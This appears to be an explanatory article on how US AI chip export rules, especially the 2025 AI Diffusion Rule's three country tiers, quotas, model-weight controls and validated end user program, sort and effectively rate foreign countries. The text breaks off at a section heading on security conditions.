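# Country tiers in US AI chip export rules as a rating of foreign jurisdictions

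## What do US chip export rules control, and what makes a country list a rating?

The United States restricts the sale of advanced AI chips, the processors used in data centers to train and run AI models. Whether an exporter can ship them freely, must ask the government first or should expect a refusal depends mostly on the destination country and where the buyer has its headquarters. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes these rules and decides on applications. In January 2025 it issued a regulation, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, that sorted the whole world into three tiers. BIS never enforced the rule and rescinded most of it in November 2026, but other country lists existed before it and remain in use.

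Such lists look much like ratings. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), for example, categorizes other countries by how well they oversee their airlines. Whether a chip list is comparable depends on what BIS is measuring and what a country can do about the result.

### Why chips, and how a license works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained its reasons for the controls in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), an October rule that revised the first chip controls from a year earlier. BIS said that AI models trained on advanced chips can improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons and surveillance systems, and that China wants the chips in order to overtake the military capabilities of the US and its allies. The uses it had in mind included planning, logistics, automatic target recognition and hypersonic missile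 guidance.

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law under which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) acts, also treats American technological leadership as part of national security. During the comment period, a member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would fill any gap US sellers left. BIS replied that it shared the concern about controls the US imposes alone. The agency's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) still pairs the protection of sensitive technology with a commitment to its worldwide adoption for legitimate commerce. ("Super intelligence" is the term US rules now use for AI.) BIS wants to keep the chips from China while letting US companies sell them to nearly everyone else, and a country list is one way to attempt both.

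The basic tool is the license requirement, which bars anyone from sending an item to a given country or customer without prior permission from the US government. It covers exports from the United States, shipments between foreign countries, and transfers within a country. It also covers many chips that never enter the United States, because BIS claims jurisdiction over certain foreign-made goods that are the direct product of US technology or software. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes Nvidia's best-known AI chips, and this claim allows the US to apply its country list to a shipment from Taiwan to Dubai.

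BIS also publishes how it will review license applications. A presumption of approval means BIS grants the license unless reviewers find a reason to refuse it, a presumption of denial means the reverse, and case-by-case review has no default. Even under a presumption of approval, the exporter still has to apply, name the customer and wait. The law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports that BIS processed applications more slowly on average in the period it covers than in the preceding years. Outsiders can't easily check how often decisions match the presumption. When a commenter asked for statistics on pending, refused and conditional licenses, BIS answered that, apart from certain requests by congressional committees, the law requires it to withhold some categories of licensing information unless release serves the national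 interest.

A license exception lets an exporter ship without applying for a license if the shipment meets set conditions. In 2023, BIS created License Exception NAC ("notified advanced computing") for chips somewhat below the top class. Exporters could use it for China after notifying BIS and giving the reviewing agencies 25 days to object. They could use it for countries of lesser concern without giving notice. The chips could not go to a military user in either case.

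### Measuring a chip

To decide which chips count as advanced, BIS uses a figure it calls total processing performance (TPP). As the think tank behind the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) explains, one multiplies the number of bits in the number format by the operations the chip performs per second, counted in trillions. Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022, performs 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers:

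TPP = 8 × 1,979 ≈ 15,800

The later H200 has the same processing performance as the H100, and MUFG's *AI Chart Weekly* (2025), a bank's newsletter, lists it at 15,800 TPP. The large totals in quotas and thresholds are easier to understand when converted to H100s. A million TPP is about 63 H100s.

Since the October 2023 rule, a data center chip has been in the most restricted class if its TPP is at least 4,800, less than a third of an H100's. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 is also in that class if its performance density, roughly its TPP per unit of chip area, is at least 5.92. BIS added the density test to stop buyers from getting around the limit by using more, smaller chips.

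TPP is a rough measure that leaves out memory. The H200 has 40% more memory bandwidth than the H100, and Nvidia reports that it runs language models up to twice as fast, yet BIS's formula gives both chips the same score. TPP can also overstate the performance of newer chips. Based on the Institute for Progress's figures, Nvidia's GB300 scores 40,000 at its 8-bit speed and 60,000 at its 4-bit speed, but AI companies had barely begun to use 4-bit arithmetic when the think tank wrote in December 2025. TPP is good enough for counting chips across borders, as long as equal scores aren't taken to mean equal usefulness.

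### How countries came to be sorted before 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already had country classes in its regulations before it wrote the chip rules. *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* sorts countries into Country Groups, which are lists of countries under the same controls. Group A consists largely of members of the international clubs that coordinate export controls, such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Group B is a long list of countries that receive favorable treatment for certain exports. Group D holds the countries of concern, with a column for each concern: national security (D:1), nuclear (D:2), chemical and biological (D:3), missile technology (D:4), and US arms embargoes (D:5), which cover China and Russia, among others. Group E is for state supporters of terrorism and for Cuba. A country can be in several groups at once, as Israel is in A, B and D.

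Before October 2023, the chip license requirement covered China and Macau. According to *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, BIS based the 2022 limits on both processing power and the speed at which chips exchange data, on the theory that AI capability comes from linking many fast chips. But within a year, chips just outside those limits turned out to be nearly as good for training AI models. And according to press reports that BIS found credible, Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centers abroad.

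BIS addressed the first problem with the new thresholds. To address the second, it required a license from 17 November 2023 for exports of the most powerful chips to every destination in D:1, D:4 or D:5, unless the country was also in A:5 or A:6, two lists of partner countries. The exception applied to Israel but not to the United Arab Emirates, which was then in D:4 and in neither partner list. JD Supra's *Commerce Department Strengthens Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Controls* cited the UAE as an example at the time.

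BIS cited diversion as its reason for the extension, meaning that an approved buyer or country passes chips on to one that may not have them. But by its own account, the countries concerned were in Group D because of national security, missile proliferation or an arms embargo. Haiti and the Central African Republic, for example, are in D:5 with China for reasons unrelated to AI chips. BIS therefore used lists drawn up for other purposes as a stand-in for diversion risk, without publishing an assessment of how likely chips were to be diverted from each country.

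The same rule introduced the headquarters test, which follows the company instead of the shipping address. If a buyer has its headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau, or if its ultimate parent does, an exporter who knows this needs a license to supply it anywhere in the world, close allies included. BIS wanted to stop Chinese firms from setting up servers in third countries and training their models there. Together the two criteria gave this result for a chip like the H100:

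| Destination | Buyer with headquarters elsewhere | Buyer with headquarters or ultimate parent in D:5 or Macau |
|---|---|---|
| D:5 or Macau | License, presumption of denial | License, presumption of denial |
| D:1 or D:4, and not in A:5 or A:6 | License, presumption of approval | License, presumption of denial |
| All other countries | No license | License |

The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg counted 22 countries under arms embargo, plus Macau, in the bottom class of the left-hand column. More than a year before the AI Diffusion Rule, an ordinary buyer of AI chips already faced one of three kinds of treatment, depending on the country. The present law is similar. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule in force since 19 November 2026 restores the license requirements for D:1, D:4 and D:5 and adds five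 more countries.

The AI Diffusion Rule moved the headquarters test for the most powerful chips into a different part of the regulations, as part of a new worldwide license requirement. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, exporters could not be sure whether the older test still applied, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, confirmed that the test dates from November 2023, that BIS still enforces it, and that it applies wherever the company is located. Until further notice, genuine data center operators could keep using and servicing the chips they already had. In June, the Bureau's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) added that the guidance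 also covers products that contain the chips.

### What a rating needs

Sorting countries is not yet rating them. A postal service sorts countries into zones and passes no judgment on anybody. A country list is a rating in the full sense when it has six elements:

1. A rater, meaning an identifiable body that decides and answers for the decision.
2. A published standard, which a government can read before anyone grades it.
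3. Evidence about that particular country, for example from inspections or seizures.
4. A grade on a scale where everyone can see which end is better.
5. A consequence that follows from the grade.
6. A way to improve the grade by changing whatever the rater measures.

With export controls, even who does the rating can be unclear. BIS publishes the Country Groups, but it copies D:5 from the State Department's list of arms embargoes, and where the two differ, the State Department's version prevails. BIS also issued the November 2026 rule, but in its announcement it described the text as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council.

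A country's grade and the consequences of that grade can change independently. China has stayed in D:5 throughout, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for certain chips bound for China and Macau with case-by-case review. The H200 is among the eligible chips, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The conditions concern the transaction and require nothing of the Chinese government. The exporter must certify sufficient supply in the United States, testing by an independent US party and safeguards against misuse.

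Countries can change groups. In 2019 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2019) moved Venezuela from Group B to the more restrictive groups D:1 through D:4. Miller & Chevalier note that the State Department ended Cambodia's arms embargo listing in November 2025 and that BIS removed the country from D:5 the following February, though it remains in D:1. Under the 2023 scheme, leaving D:5 while staying in D:1 replaces a presumption of denial with a presumption of approval. Such changes satisfy the sixth element only if the country could have known what to fix and its grade changed because it fixed it.

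What the grade measures matters just as much. It could measure a government's oversight, including whether it licenses onward sales, inspects warehouses, prosecutes smugglers and lets US officials verify where the goods are. BIS has linked penalties to conduct of this kind. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China* describes an October 2022 rule that lets the US tighten restrictions on companies whose governments prevent US checks. A government can respond to a poor mark for oversight by hiring inspectors or allowing inspections.

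Loyalty, in the sense of siding with the United States, is a separate matter, and a country cannot earn it by employing inspectors. Group A mixes the two. BIS puts members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group in column A:4 but leaves out China, Russia and Belarus, which are also members. Outsiders can check which countries are members, but BIS excludes these three in a footnote without giving a criterion.

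Diversion risk is the chance that chips sent to a place will end up somewhere else. It depends on the government, ports, resellers and who owns the local data centers, so a friendly and well-run trading hub may score badly. Singapore is in Group A, but in November 2026 BIS named it as one of five countries added because of diversion risk.

Finally, BIS can judge individual companies separately from their countries. Its Entity List names firms and other bodies that "pose a significant risk" to US security or foreign policy interests, and sets a license review policy for each (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023). Entities can also be approved by name. The United Arab Emirates has since moved from Group D to Group A, but a footnote in the Bureau of Industry and Security's table limits one of the main benefits, a license exception for trusted destinations, to approved entities in the country.

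## How did the January 2025 rule sort countries, and what did each tier allow?

Under the 2023 controls, exporters could send AI chips to most countries without a license, and BIS listed the countries for which exporters needed one. The AI Diffusion Rule instead required a license for every country, then relaxed that requirement almost completely for 18 allies, partly for most other countries, and hardly at all for countries under a US arms embargo. Commentators soon called these groups tiers one to three, numbers that do not appear in the rule's text.

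BIS published the rule on 15 January 2025 and gave exporters until 15 May to comply. BIS never enforced the rule, so no one ever had to follow the quotas below.

### A license requirement for the whole world

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) introduced a license requirement for exporting the most restricted class of data center chips, including the H100, to any country. Unless an exception applied, an exporter needed a license to send one to Britain or Japan as well as to Kazakhstan. The bureau also extended its claim of jurisdiction over foreign-made chips to shipments bound for any country.

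One reason for the worldwide requirement was that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries. If BIS adds the countries they use to a list, the buyers can move on to the next one. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, wrote a few months later that after the US put controls on Central Asia and the Middle East in 2023, smuggling appeared in Southeast Asia, and that new controls there might push it to India or Latin America. A worldwide requirement would at least let BIS see where large shipments were going.

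BIS's earlier controls aimed to keep even small numbers of chips away from certain military and intelligence services. With the January 2025 rule, BIS also wanted to influence where companies built the very large clusters that train the most advanced models, whoever owned them, so it added quotas, which the 2023 controls did not have.

According to Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025), US officials also wanted the rule to set a standard procedure for chip deals. They had spent months negotiating over chips for G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, before it agreed to drop its Chinese investments and Huawei equipment, and they did not think they could repeat that for every country and every deal.

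Chips below the performance threshold, such as Nvidia's H20, did not count toward the quotas, as Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) points out. Exporters could also ship powerful chips without a license to any country outside the bottom tier if the maker had not designed or marketed them for data centers. Another exception let private companies outside the bottom tier receive chips to develop, manufacture or store them, but not to train AI models. BIS added it to avoid disrupting the industry's supply chains, and these shipments did not count toward the quotas either.

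### Who was in each tier

The top tier consisted of Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. The regulation's list also includes the United States.

Buyers in these countries could get unlimited chips under a new license exception. The White House's announcement that "no restrictions" applied to sales to the 18 was nearly true, but each buyer had to sign a one-time certification. The buyer promised not to pass the chips to companies from outside the top tier, or to prohibited users, without permission. The buyer also promised not to rent them to such companies for training the most advanced models. For buyers whose total reached 253 million TPP, about 16,000 H100s, the exporter had to send the certification to BIS before the first shipment.

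To qualify for the exception, a buyer had to be located in a top-tier country, and both it and its ultimate parent had to be headquartered in one, so an Indian company's data center in Germany did not qualify. The rule is unclear about how BIS would have judged a license application from such a company. One paragraph gives shipments to Germany a presumption of approval without limit, while the next puts companies headquartered in India under the quota system.

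The bottom tier was Country Group D:5 plus Macau. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) lists 23 countries in D:5: Afghanistan, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, the Central African Republic, China (with Hong Kong), Cuba, Cyprus, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Eritrea, Haiti, Iran, Iraq, Lebanon, Libya, North Korea, Russia, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan, Syria, Venezuela and Zimbabwe. BIS kept its existing chip rules for this tier, including the presumption of denial and the headquarters test.

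All other countries were in the middle tier. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* (2025) puts their number at approximately 120, but this looks too low, because subtracting the other two tiers from the 193 members of the United Nations leaves about 150.

The countries in the middle tier had little in common. Harithas (2025) observes in *The AI Diffusion Framework* that India, Israel, Singapore and Switzerland shared the tier with Yemen. Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Malaysia and Indonesia, which all had plans for large data centers, were also in it. So were 19 of NATO's 32 members, including Poland, Greece, Portugal and the three Baltic states. Cyprus, a member of the European Union, was in the bottom tier with North Korea because BIS had again used a list of arms-embargoed countries.

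The rule clearly lowered the standing of some middle-tier countries. An ordinary buyer in Switzerland or Poland had needed no license under the 2023 controls but now faced a quota. The new rule treated these buyers the same as buyers in the United Arab Emirates, who had already needed a license, with a presumption of approval and no published limit.

The table shows how the rule treated a buyer whose data center and headquarters were in the same tier. The last row covers model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model.

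| | Top tier | Middle tier | Bottom tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 18 allies and the US | About 150 countries | D:5 and Macau |
| Data center chips without a license | Unlimited, after a certification | About 1,700 H100s per buyer per year | None |
| Review of license applications for chips | Presumption of approval | Presumption of approval up to the country quota, policy of denial above it | Presumption of denial |
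| Weights of the most advanced closed models | No license if the buyer meets security conditions | License, presumption of denial | License, presumption of denial |

### The reasons BIS gave for the top tier

BIS said it chose the 18 countries partly because each country's government "has implemented measures to prevent diversion of advanced technologies". Its other reason was that each country's "ecosystem", meaning roughly its companies and institutions, would encourage firms to use advanced AI in ways that served the security and foreign policy interests of the US and its allies.

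BIS could have measured the first criterion, for example by counting inspections and prosecutions, but the rule includes no such indicators and sets no minimum. It also contains no assessment of any country, either the 18 or those BIS left out.

The second reason is vaguer, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not state it consistently. When BIS explains the same list of 18 names again in connection with model weights, it describes an ecosystem that encourages uses with "significant economic benefits" and no longer mentions common security interests. Those are different tests, because a country could have a thriving AI industry and a foreign policy that Washington dislikes, or the reverse.

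Both reasons appear only in the preamble, the explanatory part of the rule. The regulation lists the countries and has no procedure for a government that wants to join them. BIS said it had consulted the Departments of Defense, Energy and State and the intelligence agencies over the previous year. They may well have assessed individual countries, but BIS published no such assessments with the rule, so a government in the middle tier could read the standard without learning where it had fallen short.

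Outsiders had to infer the criteria from the list, and they reached different conclusions. Gibson Dunn thought the common factor among middle-tier countries was Washington's belief that they had not yet adopted US-style controls on AI chips and computing power. Harithas likewise suspected an unofficial "secondary filter", under which even a firm ally needed export controls and enforcement that mirrored those of the US. *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025), published in The Diplomat, described the 18 top-tier countries as allies that had explicitly aligned with US policy toward China. The Carnegie Endowment saw a mixture of intelligence partners, close NATO allies, and countries with key roles in making AI chips, such as Taiwan and the Netherlands.

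Each reading implies different advice for a country that wants to move up. It could pass an export control law or change its China policy, but it could do very little if its place in the supply chain was decisive. Loyalty alone does not explain the list. Harithas notes that Poland and the Baltic states were missing despite their vigorous support for US security policy. Weak export controls might explain their absence, but without a published assessment that is a guess. So are Harithas's suggestions about other countries, for example that India's tradition of nonalignment and Switzerland's neutrality counted against them.

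### What the middle tier could buy

Small orders needed no license. Under an exception for "low processing performance", a buyer outside the bottom tier could receive up to 26.9 million TPP of chips per calendar year. Dividing by the H100's score of 15,832 TPP converts this into chips:

26,900,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 1,700 H100s

BIS tried to stop buyers from getting around the exception's limit. The limit covered deliveries from all sellers together, and the regulation defined the buyer as the ultimate parent company, so a group could not collect 1,700 chips for each subsidiary. The exporter had to sell directly to the buyer, not through a distributor, and obtain a signed statement that the buyer was still within its limit. For a shipment of about 200 H100s or more, the exporter also had to notify BIS beforehand. According to the White House, the overwhelming majority of chip orders were small enough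 for the exception, especially those from universities, hospitals and research organizations.

Larger orders needed a license and counted toward a country quota of 790 million TPP for the whole period from 2025 to 2027:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900 H100s

If an order fit within the country's remaining quota, BIS would review the application under a presumption of approval. Once the country had used up its quota, BIS would apply a "policy of denial". Gibson Dunn calls this a presumption of denial, but the regulation uses that milder phrase for the bottom tier. The wording for an application from Switzerland above the quota was therefore at least as harsh as the wording for one from China.

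The quota limited the total stock of newly licensed chips, not the number added each year, so a country that used it all in 2025 would have had to wait until 2028, for which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had announced no figure. Chips that arrived before 2025 did not count, and chips that broke down or left the country were supposed to stop counting. BIS planned to track the total by adding up the licenses it granted. It also put a public dashboard on its page *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) to show how much of its quota each country had used.

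One big order could have used up most of a country's quota, because the rule reserved nothing for later applicants. To guard against speculative applications, BIS required a purchase order for the actual quantity and would generally issue licenses for one year instead of the usual four. It would also generally license no more than the quantity on the purchase order, according to the regulatory text reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025).

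Every country in the middle tier, which covered most of the world, got the same quota regardless of its size or BIS's view of its government. India, with about 1.4 billion people, could license one H100 for every 28,000 inhabitants, while Iceland, with about 390,000, could license one for every eight. Countries with strict customs inspections got the same quota as countries with none, so the middle tier, if read as a rating, did not distinguish good oversight from bad.

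A country could also have imported more chips than its quota, because small orders did not count toward it and the rule did not limit the number of small buyers. Thirty unrelated companies buying 1,700 H100s each would have brought in 51,000 chips in a single year, more than the entire quota. But no single company could have built a large cluster that way, and BIS wanted to control large clusters. Data center operators that BIS had approved in advance, known as validated end users, had separate and much larger allowances.

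A government could as much as double its country's quota, to 1.58 billion TPP (about 99,800 H100s), by giving the US assurances that it would protect the chips. The rule mentions only a commitment to protect chips in line with US national security interests. The White House described broader arrangements that would also align the other country's clean energy efforts with those of the US. Neither description lists specific requirements, so the terms would have depended on negotiations led by the State and Commerce Departments. An exporter that wanted to exceed the quota could start the process by telling BIS which foreign officials to contact.

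Below the list of 18 allies, BIS intended to list the countries that had given assurances, but that second paragraph was empty when it published the rule. A country listed there would still have needed licenses and had a quota. By giving assurances, a government could get a definite reward for changing its conduct, which the top tier did not offer, but doing so did not lead to a place in the top tier.

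The number of chips a quota allowed depended on the chip model. This table gives the limits in H100s and in Nvidia's newer GB300s, using the GB300's higher score of 60,000 TPP.

| Limit | TPP | H100s | GB300s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipment that the exporter must report in advance | 3.2 million | 200 | 50 |
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 450 |
| Country quota, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 49,900 | 13,200 |
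| Country quota after full doubling | 1,580 million | 99,800 | 26,300 |

Harithas gives almost the same figure for the GB300 and argues that the quotas were shrinking. But a quota in TPP is meant to hold computing power constant, and fewer chips do not mean less computing power if each chip is faster. The quota would still have lost value in two ways. The GB300's higher score holds only for 4-bit arithmetic, and in 8-bit arithmetic a quota's worth of GB300s can do about a third less than a quota's worth of H100s. The quota also stayed fixed for three years while AI companies elsewhere were building ever larger clusters.

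### One company, three orders

Take a Swiss cloud company with no foreign parent, and suppose that nobody has yet used any of Switzerland's quota.

If the company wants 1,000 H100s, the order comes to 15.8 million TPP. This is below the limit of 26.9 million for small orders, so the order needs no license and doesn't count against the quota. The company signs the statement for its supplier, and the supplier notifies BIS before shipping because the order is above 3.2 million TPP. The company can buy roughly 700 more H100s under this limit in the same year.

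If a Swiss company ordered 40,000 H100s (633 million TPP), the supplier had to apply for a license and attach the purchase order. BIS would review the application under a presumption of approval because the order fit within Switzerland's quota of 790 million TPP. The order would use 80% of the quota, leaving about 9,900 H100s until the end of 2027 for all other Swiss buyers who needed a license. If another Swiss buyer had already obtained a license for 15,000 H100s, the order would not have fit, so the company's chances of approval depended on other Swiss purchases as well as its own security.

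An order for 120,000 H100s totals 1.9 billion TPP, which is 2.4 times the quota, so it falls under the policy of denial. Even if the Swiss government had signed an arrangement and had its quota fully doubled, the order would be about 20,000 chips too large. The company would have to become a validated end user with "national" status, which had a separate allowance that was to reach 1.899 billion TPP, almost exactly 120,000 H100s, in the first quarter of 2026.

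A German company could have bought all three amounts without a license by signing the certification.

### The control on model weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also used the list of 18 in its controls on AI model weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how a model responds to any input. Anyone who has a copy of the weights can run the model and can more easily remove the safeguards its developer built in. BIS therefore required a license to send the weights of certain models to any country.

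The control covered models trained with at least 10^26 computational operations, if they were closed (their developers had not published the weights). BIS used training computation as a proxy for a model's capability because, for a given design, more computation tends to produce a better model. According to the Carnegie Endowment, no existing model met the threshold when the rule came out. Harithas puts models of GPT-4's generation at around 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold.

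A middle-tier country's chip quota did not put this threshold out of reach. At 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second each, 50,000 H100s would need about 12 days to perform 10^26 operations:

10^26 ÷ (50,000 × 1.979 × 10^15) ≈ 1,010,000 seconds

Real training takes considerably longer because chips do not always run at their rated speed, but a run lasting several times 12 days is still feasible. BIS said the quota would let these countries develop any model "short of the frontier", which could be true only if the frontier kept moving well beyond 10^26.

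For model weights, a company's headquarters mattered more than where it stored them. A company headquartered in a top-tier country could receive weights without a license anywhere outside the bottom tier, provided it stored them in a facility that met BIS's security requirements. An American company could keep its best model's weights in such a data center in São Paulo. A Brazilian company needed a license to receive the same weights, whether in São Paulo or Paris, and faced a presumption of denial.

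The middle tier had no quota for weights and no exception for small amounts. An arrangement with the US did not change this, because the review policy for weights refers only to the 18 allies and the US. BIS was stricter with weights than with chips because anyone who obtains weights can copy them and send them around the world instantly. Unlike a shipment of smuggled chips, a single leaked copy of a model can supply any number of users.

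BIS also claimed authority over weights produced abroad if the developer had trained the model on chips subject to US rules. A French company that trained a large model in France on Nvidia chips would have had to follow the US country list when sending the weights to a customer in Poland. Gibson Dunn expected the claim to cover nearly all closed models above the threshold, but doubted that BIS could enforce it, because foreign developers might not know about the rule or might not accept it.

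Developers who published their model weights were exempt from the control. BIS judged that the benefits of open models outweighed the risks for the time being, and it knew of no open model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also exempted any closed model less capable than the best open one, since no one would have reason to steal it. The effective threshold would therefore rise as open models improved. Harithas saw an unintended incentive for companies in middle-tier countries to avoid the control by publishing their models, which would favor open development, where China was strong.

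BIS also covered cloud services, because companies can train models on rented chips. It warned US cloud providers to be suspicious when the American subsidiary of a company from outside the top tier wanted to train a model above the threshold, even on servers in the United States, because the finished weights might go straight to the parent company. The provider was then supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export the model, and to make sure someone applied for a license.

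## What did a data center abroad have to do to obtain chips?

An operator that wanted more chips than its country's quota allowed could apply to become a validated end user. Once it was approved, its suppliers could ship to its data centers without a license for each order, and according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the chips would not count against the quota. In return, the operator had to accept many conditions on its owners, suppliers, staff, buildings and customers, and let US officials inspect its sites.

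BIS created validated end user status in 2007 for companies outside the United States, and by 2024 the status was available in China and India. In October 2024, BIS added a version for data centers. Under that rule (Federal Register, 2024), BIS asked the company's own government to give Washington assurances about safe use and planned to tailor the conditions to each applicant. It expected ten applications. Three months later, the AI Diffusion Rule divided the data center program into universal and national status and introduced a standard list of conditions for both.

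### Universal and national status

Universal status was for companies based in top-tier countries. One approval covered data centers in any country outside the bottom tier, within limits on how the company spread its chips across countries. National status was open to companies based anywhere outside the bottom tier, but each approval covered only one country.

BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) gave a national holder a separate allowance in each country where it had approval. The allowance started at 633 million TPP, about 40,000 H100s, and rose in steps until it reached 5.064 billion TPP in 2027:

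5,064,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 320,000 H100s

A national holder could install about 320,000 H100s in a middle-tier country, more than six times the quota that all the unapproved buyers there had to share. The rule did not limit the number of national holders per country. If three Swiss operators had qualified, they could together have installed about 960,000 H100s in Switzerland without using any of the Swiss quota. The quota was therefore a serious obstacle mainly for countries without an operator that BIS would approve.

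The rule contradicts itself on whether a national holder also needed its government's help. Under one passage, the US "may" seek assurances from the host government before granting national status. Under another, companies from the middle tier are eligible only if the two governments have an arrangement. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) mentions no such condition. On the stricter reading, even an excellent Indian operator would have had to wait until its government reached an arrangement with Washington.

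| | Universal status | National status |
|---|---|---|
| Company's base | Top tier | Anywhere outside the bottom tier |
| Area covered | All countries outside the bottom tier | One country per approval |
| Limit on chips | Shares of the company's own total | Rising to about 320,000 H100s per company and country |
| Extra conditions at approval | None beyond the standard list | Possible, depending on the location |
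| Customer list for BIS | No | With the application and every six months |

### Applying for the status and losing it

The owner of the chips had to apply, and if a different company operated them, that company needed the status too. BIS's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 748* lists what an application had to contain, including the applicant's ownership and joint ventures, the address of each site, the chips it wanted and why it needed them. Applicants also had to submit plans for cybersecurity, staff vetting and incident response, and explain how they would keep Chinese equipment out of the data center. Someone with authority to bind the company had to sign a statement agreeing to on-site reviews by US officials.

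The January 2025 rule had extra requirements for applicants for national status. They had to name their current and potential customers, as all applicants had to under the October 2024 version, and explain how they would verify that the chips had stayed in the approved country. BIS suggested measuring how quickly the equipment exchanged signals with nearby secure servers. A signal in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a machine that replies within two milliseconds cannot be more than 200 kilometers away. A test like this could detect a server moved from Dubai to Shenzhen, but not one moved within the same city.

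Under BIS's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748*, a committee from the Departments of State, Defense, Energy and Commerce decides on applications. It has 30 days once all the agencies have the complete file, excluding time spent waiting for more information from the applicant. Approval requires a unanimous vote, but an agency that disagrees with the outcome can take the case to a higher committee. Removing an approved company requires only a majority. A rejected company can still apply for ordinary licenses.

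BIS's *§ 748.15 Authorization Validated End-User (VEU)* requires the committee to consider the applicant's compliance record and ability to prevent misuse and diversion, as well as the host country's export controls and its government's support for multilateral control regimes. The AI Diffusion Rule left this passage in place. US officials therefore had to assess foreign governments' oversight, but only when deciding on an individual company, and the rules did not require them to publish their findings.

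After approval, BIS would add the company to a public list and give it a letter to show suppliers. The company could use the chips only at its own approved facilities. A company with universal status had to notify BIS 180 days before chips went to a new data center, and 60 days before it moved chips from one country to another. BIS could respond to a planned move by requiring a license or adding conditions, so it could still object to a particular country after granting universal status.

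A holder that broke the conditions could lose its status in one country or worldwide, and BIS could also refuse it licenses. Holders had to promptly report any material change in their circumstances. BIS announced that the same committee had decided to remove three chip manufacturers in China from the older, general program: Intel Semiconductor (Dalian), Samsung China Semiconductor and SK hynix Semiconductor (China).

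### Where a universal holder could put its chips

BIS wanted companies with universal status to expand abroad without moving most of their computing power there. BIS set these limits in Supplement No. 10 to Part 748, which also contains the security conditions:

- at most 7% of the company's computing power in any one country outside the top tier
- at most 25% in all countries outside the top tier together
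- for US companies, at most 50% outside the United States

The percentages refer to the combined TPP of all the most restricted chips that the company, its subsidiaries and its parents own. For an American cloud company with one million H100s, or 15.8 billion TPP, they work out as follows:

| Location | Share of total | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| United States | At least 50% | At least 500,000 |
| All foreign countries | At most 50% | At most 500,000 |
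| All middle-tier countries | At most 25% | At most 250,000 |
| Any one middle-tier country | At most 7% | At most 70,000 |

The company would need data centers in at least four middle-tier countries to place all 250,000 chips in that tier. It could put 70,000 each in Brazil, India and Malaysia, for example, and the remaining 40,000 in Indonesia. The other 250,000 chips it could keep abroad would have to go to top-tier countries, and all of them could go to Japan. A German company of the same size would have to keep 750,000 chips in the top tier, but none of them would have to be in the United States.

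Because the limits are shares, a company could raise them by building more elsewhere. Suppose the American company already has 70,000 H100s in Malaysia and wants 10,000 more. Its worldwide total would have to reach:

80,000 ÷ 0.07 ≈ 1,143,000 H100s

It would have to add about 133,000 chips in other countries to install those 10,000 in Malaysia. This fits the White House's stated aim of letting trusted companies grow abroad while keeping frontier training at home.

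In a single middle-tier country, a company with national status could eventually have far more chips than an American company with universal status. To match the 320,000 H100s that a company with national status could have in Malaysia, a company with universal status would need about 4.6 million H100s worldwide. Companies from top-tier countries could apply for national status too, but as the rule is worded, one that also held universal status would still have had to keep all its chips within the percentage limits for universal status.

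Holders also needed permission from BIS to train a model covered by the weights control in a country outside the top tier, or to rent out chips for such training to a company based in one. They could fine-tune an existing model, meaning train it further, without permission if this took no more than 25% of the computation used for the original training. A national holder with 320,000 H100s would have had ample hardware for a prohibited run, since that many chips can perform 10^26 operations in less than two days at their rated 8-bit speed. BIS would therefore have had to rely on the holder's honesty and on its own monitoring.

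### The security conditions

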